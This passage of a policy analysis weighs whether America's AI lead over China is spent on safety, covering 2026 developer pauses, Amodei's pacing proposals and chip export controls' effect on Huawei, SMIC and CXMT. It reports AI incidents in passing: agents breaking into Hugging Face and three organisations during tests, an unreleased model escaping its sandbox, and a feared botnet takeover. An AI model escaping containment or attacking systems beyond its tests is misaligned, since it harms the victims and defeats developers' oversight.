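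## Whether American developers and governments use the lead for safety

American models stayed roughly half a year ahead of Chinese ones through 2026, so the year offers a test of whether developers with a lead will give up some of it for caution. They slowed down several times, mostly after incidents, and they seem to have worried most about American rivals.

### Anthropic's condition for pausing

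Anthropic's self-imposed Responsible Scaling Policy calls for extra safeguards as models reach set levels of capability and risk, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were not ready, but Anthropic dropped that pledge in version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

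This is the buffer argument applied as company policy. It is partly sensible, because if a careful company stops while a careless one is a month behind, the only result may be a change of leader. But the competitor does not have to be Chinese. In late November, Tom's Hardware found that practically every Western frontier developer ranked between Anthropic's best model and the best Chinese one on the Artificial Analysis index. If OpenAI is close behind Anthropic, a chip ban can't give Anthropic a significant lead, however much it slows Moonshot.

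### Why developers paused in 2026

In July, the swarm of OpenAI agents that Amodei described in his September essay broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, linked the decision to an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test models.

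In September OpenAI paused again, this time stopping the training and evaluation of its most capable models. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes one of the incidents behind this pause, in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

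Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman had already talked to his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rival companies. OpenAI was also so short of computing capacity that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company in that position may lose less by pausing a training run, because it can use some of the chips to serve customers.

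Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. In a post on 31 August, it said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In November it delayed the pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks. (Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) It also began experimenting with a 14-day wait before using a new model to help develop the next one. InfoCom reports that Anthropic says it decided on the six-week delay independently of any security incident, which makes the delay the best example of a company slowing down as a precaution.

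Even so, the size of the lead over China explains little of the change in Anthropic's behaviour. In February the company weakened its pledge to pause, and by November it was delaying its own training, while the gap stayed at about half a year. In September Amodei said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what misaligned agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

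The lead may still have helped. If a Chinese developer had been level with OpenAI in August, OpenAI might have paused for less time or not at all, though nobody can check this.

The delays were also short. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the six-week pretraining delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continues. He thinks his model slightly understates the effect. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept to it while AI took over AI research. It would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Even if every American developer did the same, this would use up at most about a seventh of a lead of some 200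 days.

### Amodei's plan for pacing the frontier

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, sets out three steps.

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, and Anthropic committed to this step alone.
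2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this needs government support, because competition law may forbid rivals to make such agreements.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei would begin the third step with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons, and might work up to a shared speed limit on AI that improves itself. Chip controls support this step. He argued that American companies should not slow down alone while Chinese companies are free to advance, and that a wider lead over the next three to five years could give both countries more room to negotiate limits later.

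If a dangerous swarm could appear within a year, developers need to slow down long before a wider lead produces an agreement with China. Amodei had started acting without such an agreement by the time he published Part 2 on 30 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei now answers the worry about China by saying that the United States has other ways to restrain it and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. In this answer, the lead serves the same purpose as in the buffer argument.

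Part 2 proposes five principles for legislation:

- Developers assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or bodies they license, test frontier models.
- Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
- Developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, and an agency can lengthen the wait.
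- The government can block a model that passes a capability threshold without matching safety measures, even before release.

Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, writes that the testing and blocking powers together come close to a licence to train. He adds that Amodei had also considered capping the compute that companies use for research, but now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. Lifland still favours the caps. He estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait, if companies applied it to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, and he wants a longer wait.

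The five principles don't include chip controls, which Amodei asks for separately through the three bills in the defence package. In June, he had written that chip controls and the other measures that keep options open "are not enough", but no provision in the three bills depends on the domestic rules. By early December the chip bills were close to a vote while the five principles were still an outline, so Congress may well protect the lead without requiring anyone to use it carefully.

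A columnist in The New Indian Express objected, in *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, that Amodei wants the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The columnist drew on a preprint from the Belgian university KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. The preprint models a race between two players, and in the case it labels "Subversion" the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to overtake. The columnist says this case ends when the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more, and that cutting its chip supply doesn't end it. This is a good objection to relying on chip controls to bring about an agreement, but a weaker one to a short slowdown, since a laggard with fewer chips can't sprint as far.

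### How the industry replied

Altman agreed that the industry needed to "pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also backed Amodei. According to Outlook India, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would be a much smaller change than Amodei proposed.

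On the day Amodei published Part 2, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how far a superintelligence's abilities may exceed people's, and to have developers show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. They would measure progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that developers' scores are hard to compare, and that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's own. Altman and Brockman don't say who would enforce the limits. Parekh considers this the main difference from Amodei, who wants Congress to pass a law.

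Critics doubt that voluntary promises will hold. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to go public. He does not think the industry should police itself. Mowshowitz praised the evaluator commitments but found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had given evaluators the same full access as an employee, partly because the companies want to protect their secrets.

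In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI development. They wrote that every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

### China as an argument against regulation

Within days, President Trump rejected the call to slow down, calling fear of AI a "hoax" and saying, "Whoever wins AI, wins." According to The New Indian Express, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China led, "nothing else would matter". Chinese state media also dismissed Amodei's plan.

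The administration had made a similar argument against state laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an order to curtail state regulation of AI, on the grounds that American companies were in a race with adversaries and could win only if they were free of cumbersome rules. 80,000 Hours quotes his former AI adviser David Sacks as saying that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China", "so really, every month counts."

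Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar, answered this reasoning in a 2025 essay, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He argued that a lead in AI lasts only months because capabilities spread quickly, while a country that dismantles its oversight to gain one loses protection for much longer. If every country does the same, all of them end up with more dangerous AI and none with a durable advantage. The argument is weakest where it assumes that leads don't last. If AI soon speeds up its own development, as Amodei expects, a lead of a few months might become permanent, though oversight would also matter most then. Abiri's argument is also stronger against deregulation than against chip controls, which can lengthen the lead without weakening domestic safety rules.

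Supporters of the controls hope that a longer lead would make the China argument less persuasive. Events since 2025 give little support to that hope. In written answers published by the U.S. Congress (2025), Anthropic estimated that DeepSeek's R1 had temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to 6. But Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI safety on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1 and a week before investors panicked about it, so a shrinking lead can't explain that decision.

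The US government became more cautious in 2026, but again the lead was not the cause. Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, alarmed the administration that spring. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, described the result as a "de facto involuntary licensing pre-approval regime", according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. At the end of September, Trump and the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The gap with China barely changed over those months, so a growing lead does not explain the added caution.

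China regulated AI while it was behind the United States. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, told ChinaTalk that Chinese companies held up releases for three to six months in 2023 while regulators wrote rules for generative AI and worked through the first approvals. Beijing was mainly worried about political content. A government that fears something enough will apparently accept a delay, whether it is ahead or behind.

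The China argument also takes two forms, and only one should weaken as the lead grows. Sacks said that every month counts, but losing a month matters far less to a country with a two-year lead than to one with a six-month lead. Trump said that winning is all that matters, and on that view a larger lead gives the country more to protect. Amodei uses a version of this second argument when he rejects a full pause on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

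The midterm elections may matter more than the size of the lead. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Parekh writes that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill for 2027, though Trump would still have to sign it.

### Whether the United States could slow down and stay ahead

Some analysts think competition with China is a weak argument against safety rules even at the present lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (November 2025) estimated America's compute advantage at about ten to one, equivalent to a lead of one to two years, and argued that the effect of safety rules was too small to matter. The observable lead is shorter, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models.

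The December 2026 analysis by ChinaTalk takes that learning into account and asks what would happen to the lead in two scenarios.

In the first scenario, the government limits developers' compute or their use of AI to automate AI research. ChinaTalk expects this to use up a chunk of the lead but not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last, so a developer that gives up a large share of its chips falls back less than one might expect.

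The Institute for Progress estimates that America's sixteenfold compute advantage is worth a 13-month lead, so limits on compute would shorten that lead by roughly three and a quarter months each time they halved the advantage. Distillation shortens the lead by 6.5 months, which may be a fixed amount or half of whatever lead compute provides.

| Compute American developers give up | Advantage that remains | Lead if distillation recovers a fixed 6.5 months | Lead if distillation recovers half |
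|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 to 1 | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 8 to 1 | about 3 months | about 5 months |
| Three quarters | 4 to 1 | none | about 3 months |

So ChinaTalk's conclusion holds for a 50% cut but is doubtful for a 75% cut. Counting unreleased models, as ChinaTalk does, would add about two months to every figure. The calculation assumes that compute will keep producing capability at the past rate.

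That assumption is least reliable for limits on automated research. If AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, a Chinese developer without such limits could gain ground much faster than its chips would suggest. The three and a half to five months that Lifland gives for a long waiting period would use up more than half of the observed lead if Chinese developers kept their present speed. They might slow down, because they would have fewer new American models to copy.

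ChinaTalk's other scenario, which relies on that effect, has American developers keep building at full speed but hold new models back longer to test them. Suppose following American work saves Chinese developers six months, and American companies hold each model for an extra six months. Chinese developers then lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the balance may hardly change, and the true gap might even widen.

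Holding models back cuts off only some of what Chinese developers learn from American companies, because spies can still steal models and researchers talk. It will also deprive Chinese developers of much less if American companies succeed in blocking distillation by other means.

A six-month hold could also leave the models that Americans can buy about level with Chinese ones, even while better American systems remain unreleased. ChinaTalk expects American developers to lose some revenue, though not necessarily to Chinese companies. The delay would not prevent dangers that arise before release, such as the escape of an unreleased model from OpenAI's sandbox.

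ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate on its own without an agreement with China. Mowshowitz also thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei assumes. Lifland agrees that a domestic slowdown would help but thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, far longer than any lead the United States has. He wants American developers to pause research now, partly to convince Beijing that Washington is serious, and to negotiate a joint slowdown. He would resume only if that failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China, while trying to slow China down.

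## Whether the controls speed up China's own chip industry

When Chinese companies cannot buy chips abroad, they become customers for Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has repeatedly said that Washington forced his company to give up a $50 billion market to Huawei. If he is right, the controls speed up indigenization, the replacement of foreign technology with domestic technology. China would then stop needing American chips sooner, and the United States would lose both its lead in compute and its best means of regaining it.

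### How a ban can help the industry it targets

If free to choose, most Chinese companies would buy Nvidia's chips, which are faster and which their engineers already know how to program. Under a ban, some smuggle or rent them, and the rest turn to Chinese suppliers. Baptista and Pan report figures from the market research firm IDC for the first half of 2026 in *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. Nvidia's shipments to China fell by 44 percent to 678,000 chips, or 34 percent of the market. Huawei's rose from a little over 300,000 a year earlier to 572,000, or 28 percent. Four smaller Chinese suppliers, including the chip units of Alibaba and Baidu, together had 19 percent.

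Those sales pay for the next generation of chips. The chip designer Cambricon doubled its revenue in the first half of 2026, to 6 billion yuan (about $890 million). *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that third-quarter revenue at another designer, Moore Threads, was almost 19 times that of a year before, though it started from very little. Sales also bring experience. Chip factories learn why their chips fail by making many of them, and makers of chipmaking machines can improve them only if some factory tries them. *Chinese semiconductor firms report strong performances*, also in Global Times, reports that Chinese factories are moving from cautious trials of Chinese machines to buying them in bulk.

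The Chinese state adds money and pressure. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes how Ding Xuexiang, one of China's leaders, controls both the Communist Party's science and technology commission and the group that approves chip company mergers and directs research funds to "bottleneck technologies". Since 2022 Beijing has also been pooling computing power from across the country in a national network. The government requires companies to seek approval before they import even the Nvidia chips that American rules allow.

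The last step, software, may be the hardest to undo. For years most AI developers wrote their programs on top of CUDA, Nvidia's programming tools, so changing chips meant months of rewriting. Huawei wants its Ascend chips to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026). DeepSeek has worked with Huawei's chips for more than a year and recently released tools that make them easier for other developers to use, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. Huawei's chip subsidiary says leading AI developers consider CUDA much less important than they did two years ago. Huawei has an obvious interest in saying so, but each team that switches leaves tools and fixes for the next one.

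### Where the process gets stuck

Huawei designs chips but relies on other companies to mass-produce them. SMIC is the only Chinese manufacturer that mass-produces 7-nanometre-class processors, and Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, count 15 Chinese designers competing for its limited capacity. SMIC's factories ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026. The Standard's *Chinese chipmaker SMIC increases prices on strong AI demand* reports that SMIC spent $3.4 billion on new plant and equipment in the first half of the year, barely more than the year before, so its higher profits had not yet led it to expand much faster.

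SMIC's chips are also less advanced. Nvidia last made an AI chip at 7 nanometres in 2020. SMIC has since packed its transistors more tightly, but a phone processor that technicians took apart this summer was still much less efficient than foreign rivals (Lee 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*). A less efficient chip uses more electricity for the same work, but this matters less in China than elsewhere because the country has plenty of cheap power.

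SMIC needs machines to expand. *Inside Beijing's Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (Dohmen and Feldgoise, 2026) presents the Center for Security and Emerging Technology's data on Chinese toolmakers' share of the world market in 2025. Chinese companies did best in the machines that polish wafers, etch patterns into them and deposit thin films. They had almost none of the market for lithography, the step that prints the circuit pattern.

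Their share inside China is much larger, though the figure depends on whether it measures machines or spending. *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs* (Wang, 2026) gives their share of installed machines. *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'* (이, 2026), a Korean trade-press report on the same Chinese research, also gives their share of spending.

| What is counted | Chinese share in 2025 | Chinese share in 2024 | Source |
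|---|---|---|---|
| Machines installed in Chinese chip factories | 35% | about 25% | Wang |
| Money spent on machines in China | 23% | not given | 이 |
| Machines for older processes in Chinese factories | 55% | 35% | Global Times |
| World market for etching and cleaning machines | 10.2% | not given | Dohmen and Feldgoise |
| World market for lithography machines | 0.2% | not given | Dohmen and Feldgoise |

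The gap between 35 percent of machines and 23 percent of spending suggests that Chinese factories buy the cheaper machines at home and the expensive ones abroad. *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that nine of the ten listed Chinese toolmakers increased their revenue by between 14 and 49 percent in the first half of 2026, but that their gross margins mostly did not rise.

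Lithography isn't what limits Huawei this year. iXBT's *Китай накопил 343 установки ASML для выпуска 7-нм чипов* (2026) reports an American think tank's count of 343 ASML immersion machines in China at the start of 2026. Immersion machines print through a layer of water and can produce 7-nanometre chips if a factory repeats the printing several times. About 270 of them are one model, the NXT:1980i. Chinese chipmakers imported roughly 90 of that model in 2024 and 89 in 2025, after the controls began. The think tank estimates that one such machine could support production of more than 100,000 chips a year in the class of Huawei's Ascend 910C, if the factory had all the other machines it needed. At that rate, about a dozen could cover Huawei's present output. China therefore has enough of these machines for years of 7-nanometre production, which the equipment controls failed to prevent.

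The constraint will tighten when SMIC tries to make more advanced chips, because China can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print much finer patterns. Soha's *Cuộc đua máy quang khắc* reports the bank UBS's view that China is where ASML was in 2004, could mass-produce its own immersion machines in two to five years, and will not have usable EUV machines within a decade. A state-owned company in Shanghai reportedly started building immersion machines this year and plans to build 20 in 2027, but no chipmaker has confirmed using one, and fitting a wholly new machine into a production line takes at least two years. China also finished an EUV prototype in early 2025, which has produced EUV light but no chips.

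China's most damaging chip shortage is now in high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers build by stacking memory chips. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reports that no Chinese company makes it in volume and that Huawei ships its own without saying who manufactures it. CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary working memory (DRAM), decided this autumn to start limited production of an advanced type called HBM3E. The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* cites two unnamed people who put CXMT's yield, the share of its output that works, at 20 to 30 percent. The Korean market leader, SK Hynix, gets about 70 percent.

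An Ascend 910C needs eight stacks of memory, so a million of these chips need eight million working stacks. A factory with a 70 percent yield would have to make about 11 million stacks to get that many, while one with a 25 percent yield would have to make 32 million. Huawei and three other Chinese designers have raised their chip prices by 20 to 50 percent as memory costs rose. Some buyers get foreign memory through unofficial channels at several times the normal price.

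Analysts disagree about how long China's memory gap will last. The consultancy Futurum calls it "one cycle, not one decade" in *Escape Velocity* and expects China to have a chance to catch up around 2028. Laila Khawaja of the research firm Gavekal Technologies says the gap is "hard to close", according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). Futurum treats CXMT's product as equivalent to the Korean HBM3E of 2024. But one of the people who described the yields said it performed more like the generation before HBM3E in testing, so Futurum's estimate of a one-generation gap looks optimistic.

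### Testing the 4 percent estimate

In its paper *2028*, Anthropic argued that there is little evidence that China's development of its own chips will threaten American leadership. It quoted an estimate that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. The estimate comes from McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which the Council on Foreign Relations published after Trump allowed H200 sales to China.

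McGuire multiplied the number of chips each company would make by the TPP of each chip. In his median forecast, Huawei makes one million chips in 2026, which gives it under 3 percent of Nvidia's total, and two million in 2027, which gives it 1 percent. The figures Anthropic quoted come from a second forecast, more favourable to Huawei, in which McGuire doubled Huawei's output to show that it still would not catch up.

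Based on IDC's figures, Huawei will ship about 1.1 million chips in 2026 if its second-half shipments match its first-half shipments. That is slightly above McGuire's median and far below his generous forecast. By his method, it equals 2 to 3 percent of Nvidia's output. David Feith's June testimony, on the Hudson Institute site, cites a lower estimate by the Institute for Progress, which expects Huawei to make 1 to 2 percent as much computing capacity as the United States. The US total includes American chipmakers other than Nvidia.

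The true figure could be lower still. TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend processor dies (the pieces of silicon inside a finished chip) for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, and Huawei may still be using them up. If so, shipments in 2026 would overstate what Chinese factories can make. McGuire also relied on advertised speeds, while DeepSeek's researchers found that the Ascend 910C performed 60 percent as well as an H100.

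But forecasters have also underestimated Huawei. The Commerce Department said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, and IDC counted more than 300,000 Huawei shipments in the first half alone. McGuire's forecast of 2 percent for 2027 is also out of date. He assumed that every Huawei chip that year would be an Ascend 950, because the next generation, the 960, wasn't due until the last quarter. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that in September 2026 Huawei brought the training version of the 960 forward by three quarters. By Huawei's published specifications, the 960 is about twice as fast as the 950. If Huawei made nothing else in 2027, its share would double, to 4 percent on the generous forecast and 2 percent on the median. Huawei admits it can't make enough chips to meet demand, so a full switch in one year is unlikely.

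The estimate is therefore still roughly right. Huawei makes a few percent of what Nvidia makes, and that share may well fall even as Huawei's output nearly doubles each year, because Nvidia is growing from a much larger base. The share does not measure how much Chinese companies depend on Huawei, because most of Nvidia's chips go to American customers. Inside China, the Chinese suppliers named by IDC already sell almost half of all AI chips by number. The Institute for Progress forecasts that American designs will supply about 65 percent of China's compute in 2027, which would leave roughly a third for Chinese designs. Huawei can be far smaller than Nvidia and still be large enough to support Chinese toolmakers, memory makers and programmers.

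### What Beijing had planned before 2022

Much of this would have happened anyway. China set up its national chip fund, the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, in 2014. In 2015 it adopted Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that aimed to raise the domestic share of core components and materials to 70 percent by 2025. CXMT started in 2016 with government money. Supporters of the controls, including Anthropic, point to this history to argue that Beijing was already determined to replace foreign chips and did not need the controls to prompt it.

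Beijing wanted a chip industry before the American export rule of October 2022, but that doesn't show how hard it would have pushed without American controls, or whether Chinese companies would have gone along. China's state chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in its first round, 204 billion in its second in 2019 and 344 billion in its third in 2024. The third round, the only one after the 2022 rule, was about as large as the first two together. But the fund had already been growing, and the second round came after the first Trump administration had begun to restrict sales to Chinese companies. Comparing the years before and after October 2022 therefore understates the effect of American pressure, which had already cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020.

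Among Chinese chipmakers, memory makers have probably benefited least from the controls. CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was seven times that of a year earlier, and its share of world DRAM revenue reached 9 percent, but a worldwide memory shortage raised earnings across the industry. SK Hynix's operating profit also rose more than sevenfold. Morgan Stanley expects CXMT, which is spending the proceeds of an AI boom that began in America, to have about 15 percent of the world's DRAM capacity by 2028.

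The controls' effect on SMIC is harder to judge. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* argues that export controls were the main cause of the company's recent growth because they kept Chinese demand for AI chips away from TSMC. The timing fits this explanation poorly. In 2023, the first full year of the controls, SMIC's factories ran at 75 percent of capacity and its profit fell by more than 60 percent. It still had overcapacity in 2024 and only began raising prices at the end of 2025. Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, attributed its 2026 growth mostly to parts that surround AI processors, such as power-management chips. The American chip ban does not cover these parts.

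The controls have probably helped China's toolmakers most. A Chinese factory that has a working American or Japanese machine has little reason to risk its output on an untried Chinese one, unless it fears that the foreign supplier will be forbidden to repair or replace the machine. The rise in the Chinese-made share of installed machines from 25 to 35 percent in a single year is consistent with that fear. The Korean report attributes the rise to American sanctions and a worldwide shortage of chipmaking machines. Wang Peng, a Chinese scholar quoted in Global Times, also credited several forces "rather than a single driver".

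Few studies separate these causes carefully. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found in 2024 that after Washington restricted exports to certain Chinese companies, their American suppliers became more likely to end relationships with Chinese customers, including ones the rules didn't target, and did not replace them with customers at home or in friendly countries. The suppliers lost about $130 billion in combined stock market value, and their profits, employment and bank borrowing fell. The study supports Huang's complaint that American companies pay for the controls, but because it measures the damage to American sellers, it is only indirect evidence that Chinese competitors took their place. Nvidia also loses less while chips are scarce, because it can sell elsewhere what it cannot sell to China. McGuire notes that the company can barely meet American demand.

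### When Beijing turned down American chips

In July 2025 the US government promised to allow sales of Nvidia's H20 again, and the Chinese government discouraged companies from buying it. In 2026 the Chinese government also discouraged them from buying the much faster H200, and ServerNews reports that H200 sales came to less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If China turns down chips it is allowed to buy, the US ban can't be the only reason Chinese companies use Huawei's.

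McGuire thinks Beijing's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to obtain better chips. The only alternative he considers is that Beijing doesn't understand how few chips China can make. The negotiating explanation was plausible in December 2025, when the refusal seemed to have worked. It is less plausible now, because Beijing was offered a better chip, the H200, and discouraged companies from buying that too. Beijing may still be holding out for Nvidia's Blackwell generation, but a government that only wanted more compute would have taken the H200s while it waited.

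The order of events points to a different answer. Before April 2025, while the H20 was legal, Chinese companies bought it in large numbers and Beijing did not stop them. Then Washington suddenly required a licence. ServerNews reports that the decision alarmed Chinese officials, who began urging companies to switch to domestic chips, and that this push was well under way by the time Trump allowed the H200. Eric Xu, a head of Huawei, makes a similar argument when he admits that his chips are slower but says that their supply is guaranteed. He also says that Chinese people won't accept a future in which outsiders decide whether they can have a product.

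The Chinese state is now driving the switch to Chinese chips, and the American ban gave it a reason to. Chinese companies are reluctant. They pay smugglers high prices for Nvidia's chips, and in a June survey reported by Tom's Hardware, 60 Chinese technology executives expected their companies to raise the local share of their AI chip spending from 30 percent to 46 percent within a year. More than half would still go to foreign chips.

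This weakens an argument on each side. Nvidia says that selling to China keeps Chinese companies dependent on American technology, but Beijing can ration the imports, use them to fill its worst shortages and keep the rest of the market for Huawei. Anthropic quotes an executive of a Chinese cloud company who dismissed the worry that importing American chips would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. Supporters of the controls can't say that Beijing would have behaved the same way without them, since it let the H20 in until Washington cut it off. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in Chinese state media, quotes Chinese industry observers who call substitution irreversible whether the United States tightens or relaxes the controls. They have reason to tell Washington that its policy is futile, but Beijing's treatment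 of the H200 is consistent with their claim.

Washington's reversals may have been worse than either a steady ban or steady sales. A steady ban would at least have denied China the compute, and steady sales would have given Beijing less cause for alarm. By switching between the two, the US showed Beijing that American supply was unreliable but didn't keep the chips out for long.

### What the shortage did to Chinese models

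Companies with few chips also have reason to write software that needs fewer. DeepSeek used H800s to train the models that made it famous, and had to find ways around the chips' slow links. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such cases form a pattern. It combined policy documents, model releases, scientific papers and patents with records from GitHub, where programmers share code.

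In their main test, Jin and colleagues counted "forks", the copies that programmers make of a shared project in order to change it, in the weeks around major American policy events, including new export controls. Projects on language models associated with China gained 0.143 extra forks per project per week, or about one every seven weeks. Those associated with the United States gained 0.012, or about one every year and a half. The difference was largest around the export controls that directly restricted access to chips. After the 2022 rule, Chinese researchers also worked more on ways to save compute, such as compressing models and adjusting only a small part of a model's weights.

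Jin and colleagues describe these results as associations. American programmers are an imperfect comparison because other changes were affecting Chinese programmers at the same time. ChatGPT came out less than two months after the October 2022 rule, and OpenAI did not offer it in China, which gave Chinese programmers a reason unrelated to chips to work with downloadable models. Beijing had also been promoting open and collaborative development since 2015. The controls probably strengthened an existing tendency.

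Publishing a model's weights lets anyone remove its safeguards, so if the controls encourage Chinese developers to publish theirs, they add to one of the dangers that safety advocates cite to justify the controls. The best-supported link, though, is between the controls and programmers' use of open models. Companies also publish models to win customers and outside help, and Anthropic says some Chinese developers now keep their best models private even though the controls remain.

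Efficient methods are a smaller worry. Anthropic argues that better methods multiply the value of compute but can't replace it, since a company with more chips can use the same methods and run more experiments to find new ones. The shortage may have made Chinese researchers more inventive, but American developers also benefit from the methods those researchers publish. They can copy them faster than China can make chips, and they have about 16 times the compute to use them with.

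### When the balance would tip

The controls reduce China's compute now but may increase it later, so whether they help depends on when advanced AI arrives. Amodei told ChinaTalk that China would probably catch up in chips within 10 to 15 years, but he called a span that long "almost irrelevant" because he expected the decisive years to come by 2030.

This illustration assumes that American developers have 100 units of compute every year. Under the controls, Chinese developers have about 6, which is today's ratio of 16 to one. If they could buy freely, their spending would give them about 13. Once Chinese factories make chips as good as anyone's, the illustration gives Chinese developers 25 units, because domestic chips are cheaper and the state subsidises them. The factories reach that point in 2037 under the controls, the middle of Amodei's range. Without the controls they reach it in 2042,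 because Chinese companies keep buying from Nvidia and the domestic industry grows more slowly. The 25 units and the five-year difference are invented. The last column uses the earlier estimate that each doubling of the American advantage in compute adds a little over three months to the American lead.

| Advanced AI arrives in | China's compute with controls | China's compute without controls | Effect of the controls on the American lead |
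|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 6 | 13 | 3 to 4 months longer |
| 2039 | 25 | 13 | about 3 months shorter |
| 2045 | 25 | 25 | none |

In reality the change would be gradual. On Amodei's timeline the controls help, and they would still have lengthened the lead over China in 2030 even if Chinese factories succeeded in 2031 instead of 2037. The conclusion for 2030 would change only if China could make chips as good as foreign ones, in quantity, within about three years. UBS doesn't expect usable Chinese EUV machines within ten years, and even Futurum's optimistic forecast for 2028 covers only memory chips.

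In this example, someone who expects advanced AI in the late 2030s should reach the opposite conclusion, and someone who expects it in the mid-2040s should conclude that the controls make no difference. Much depends on the five-year figure, which is invented. If Beijing's plans would have produced a competitive industry almost as soon without American pressure, as supporters of the controls believe, the harmful period shrinks to a year or so. If Chinese companies would have kept buying Nvidia's chips indefinitely, as Huang's argument implies, the harm starts in 2037 and never ends. The events of 2025 suggest that the controls brought the date forward by some years, but nobody has measured how many.

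The two kinds of control also move that date in opposite directions. A ban on chips brings it forward by giving Huawei customers. Limits on chipmaking equipment push it back by making it harder for SMIC and CXMT to serve those customers, although in time they also create a market for Chinese toolmakers. A safety advocate who thinks advanced AI may take until the late 2030s therefore has a better case for the equipment controls than for the chip ban. Washington has done something close to the reverse. In 2024 and 2025 it let Chinese factories import about 180 of ASML's NXT:1980i machines, and in the same two years it cut off Nvidia's H20 and turned Beijing against relying on that chip.

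## Whether the controls make the rivalry more hostile

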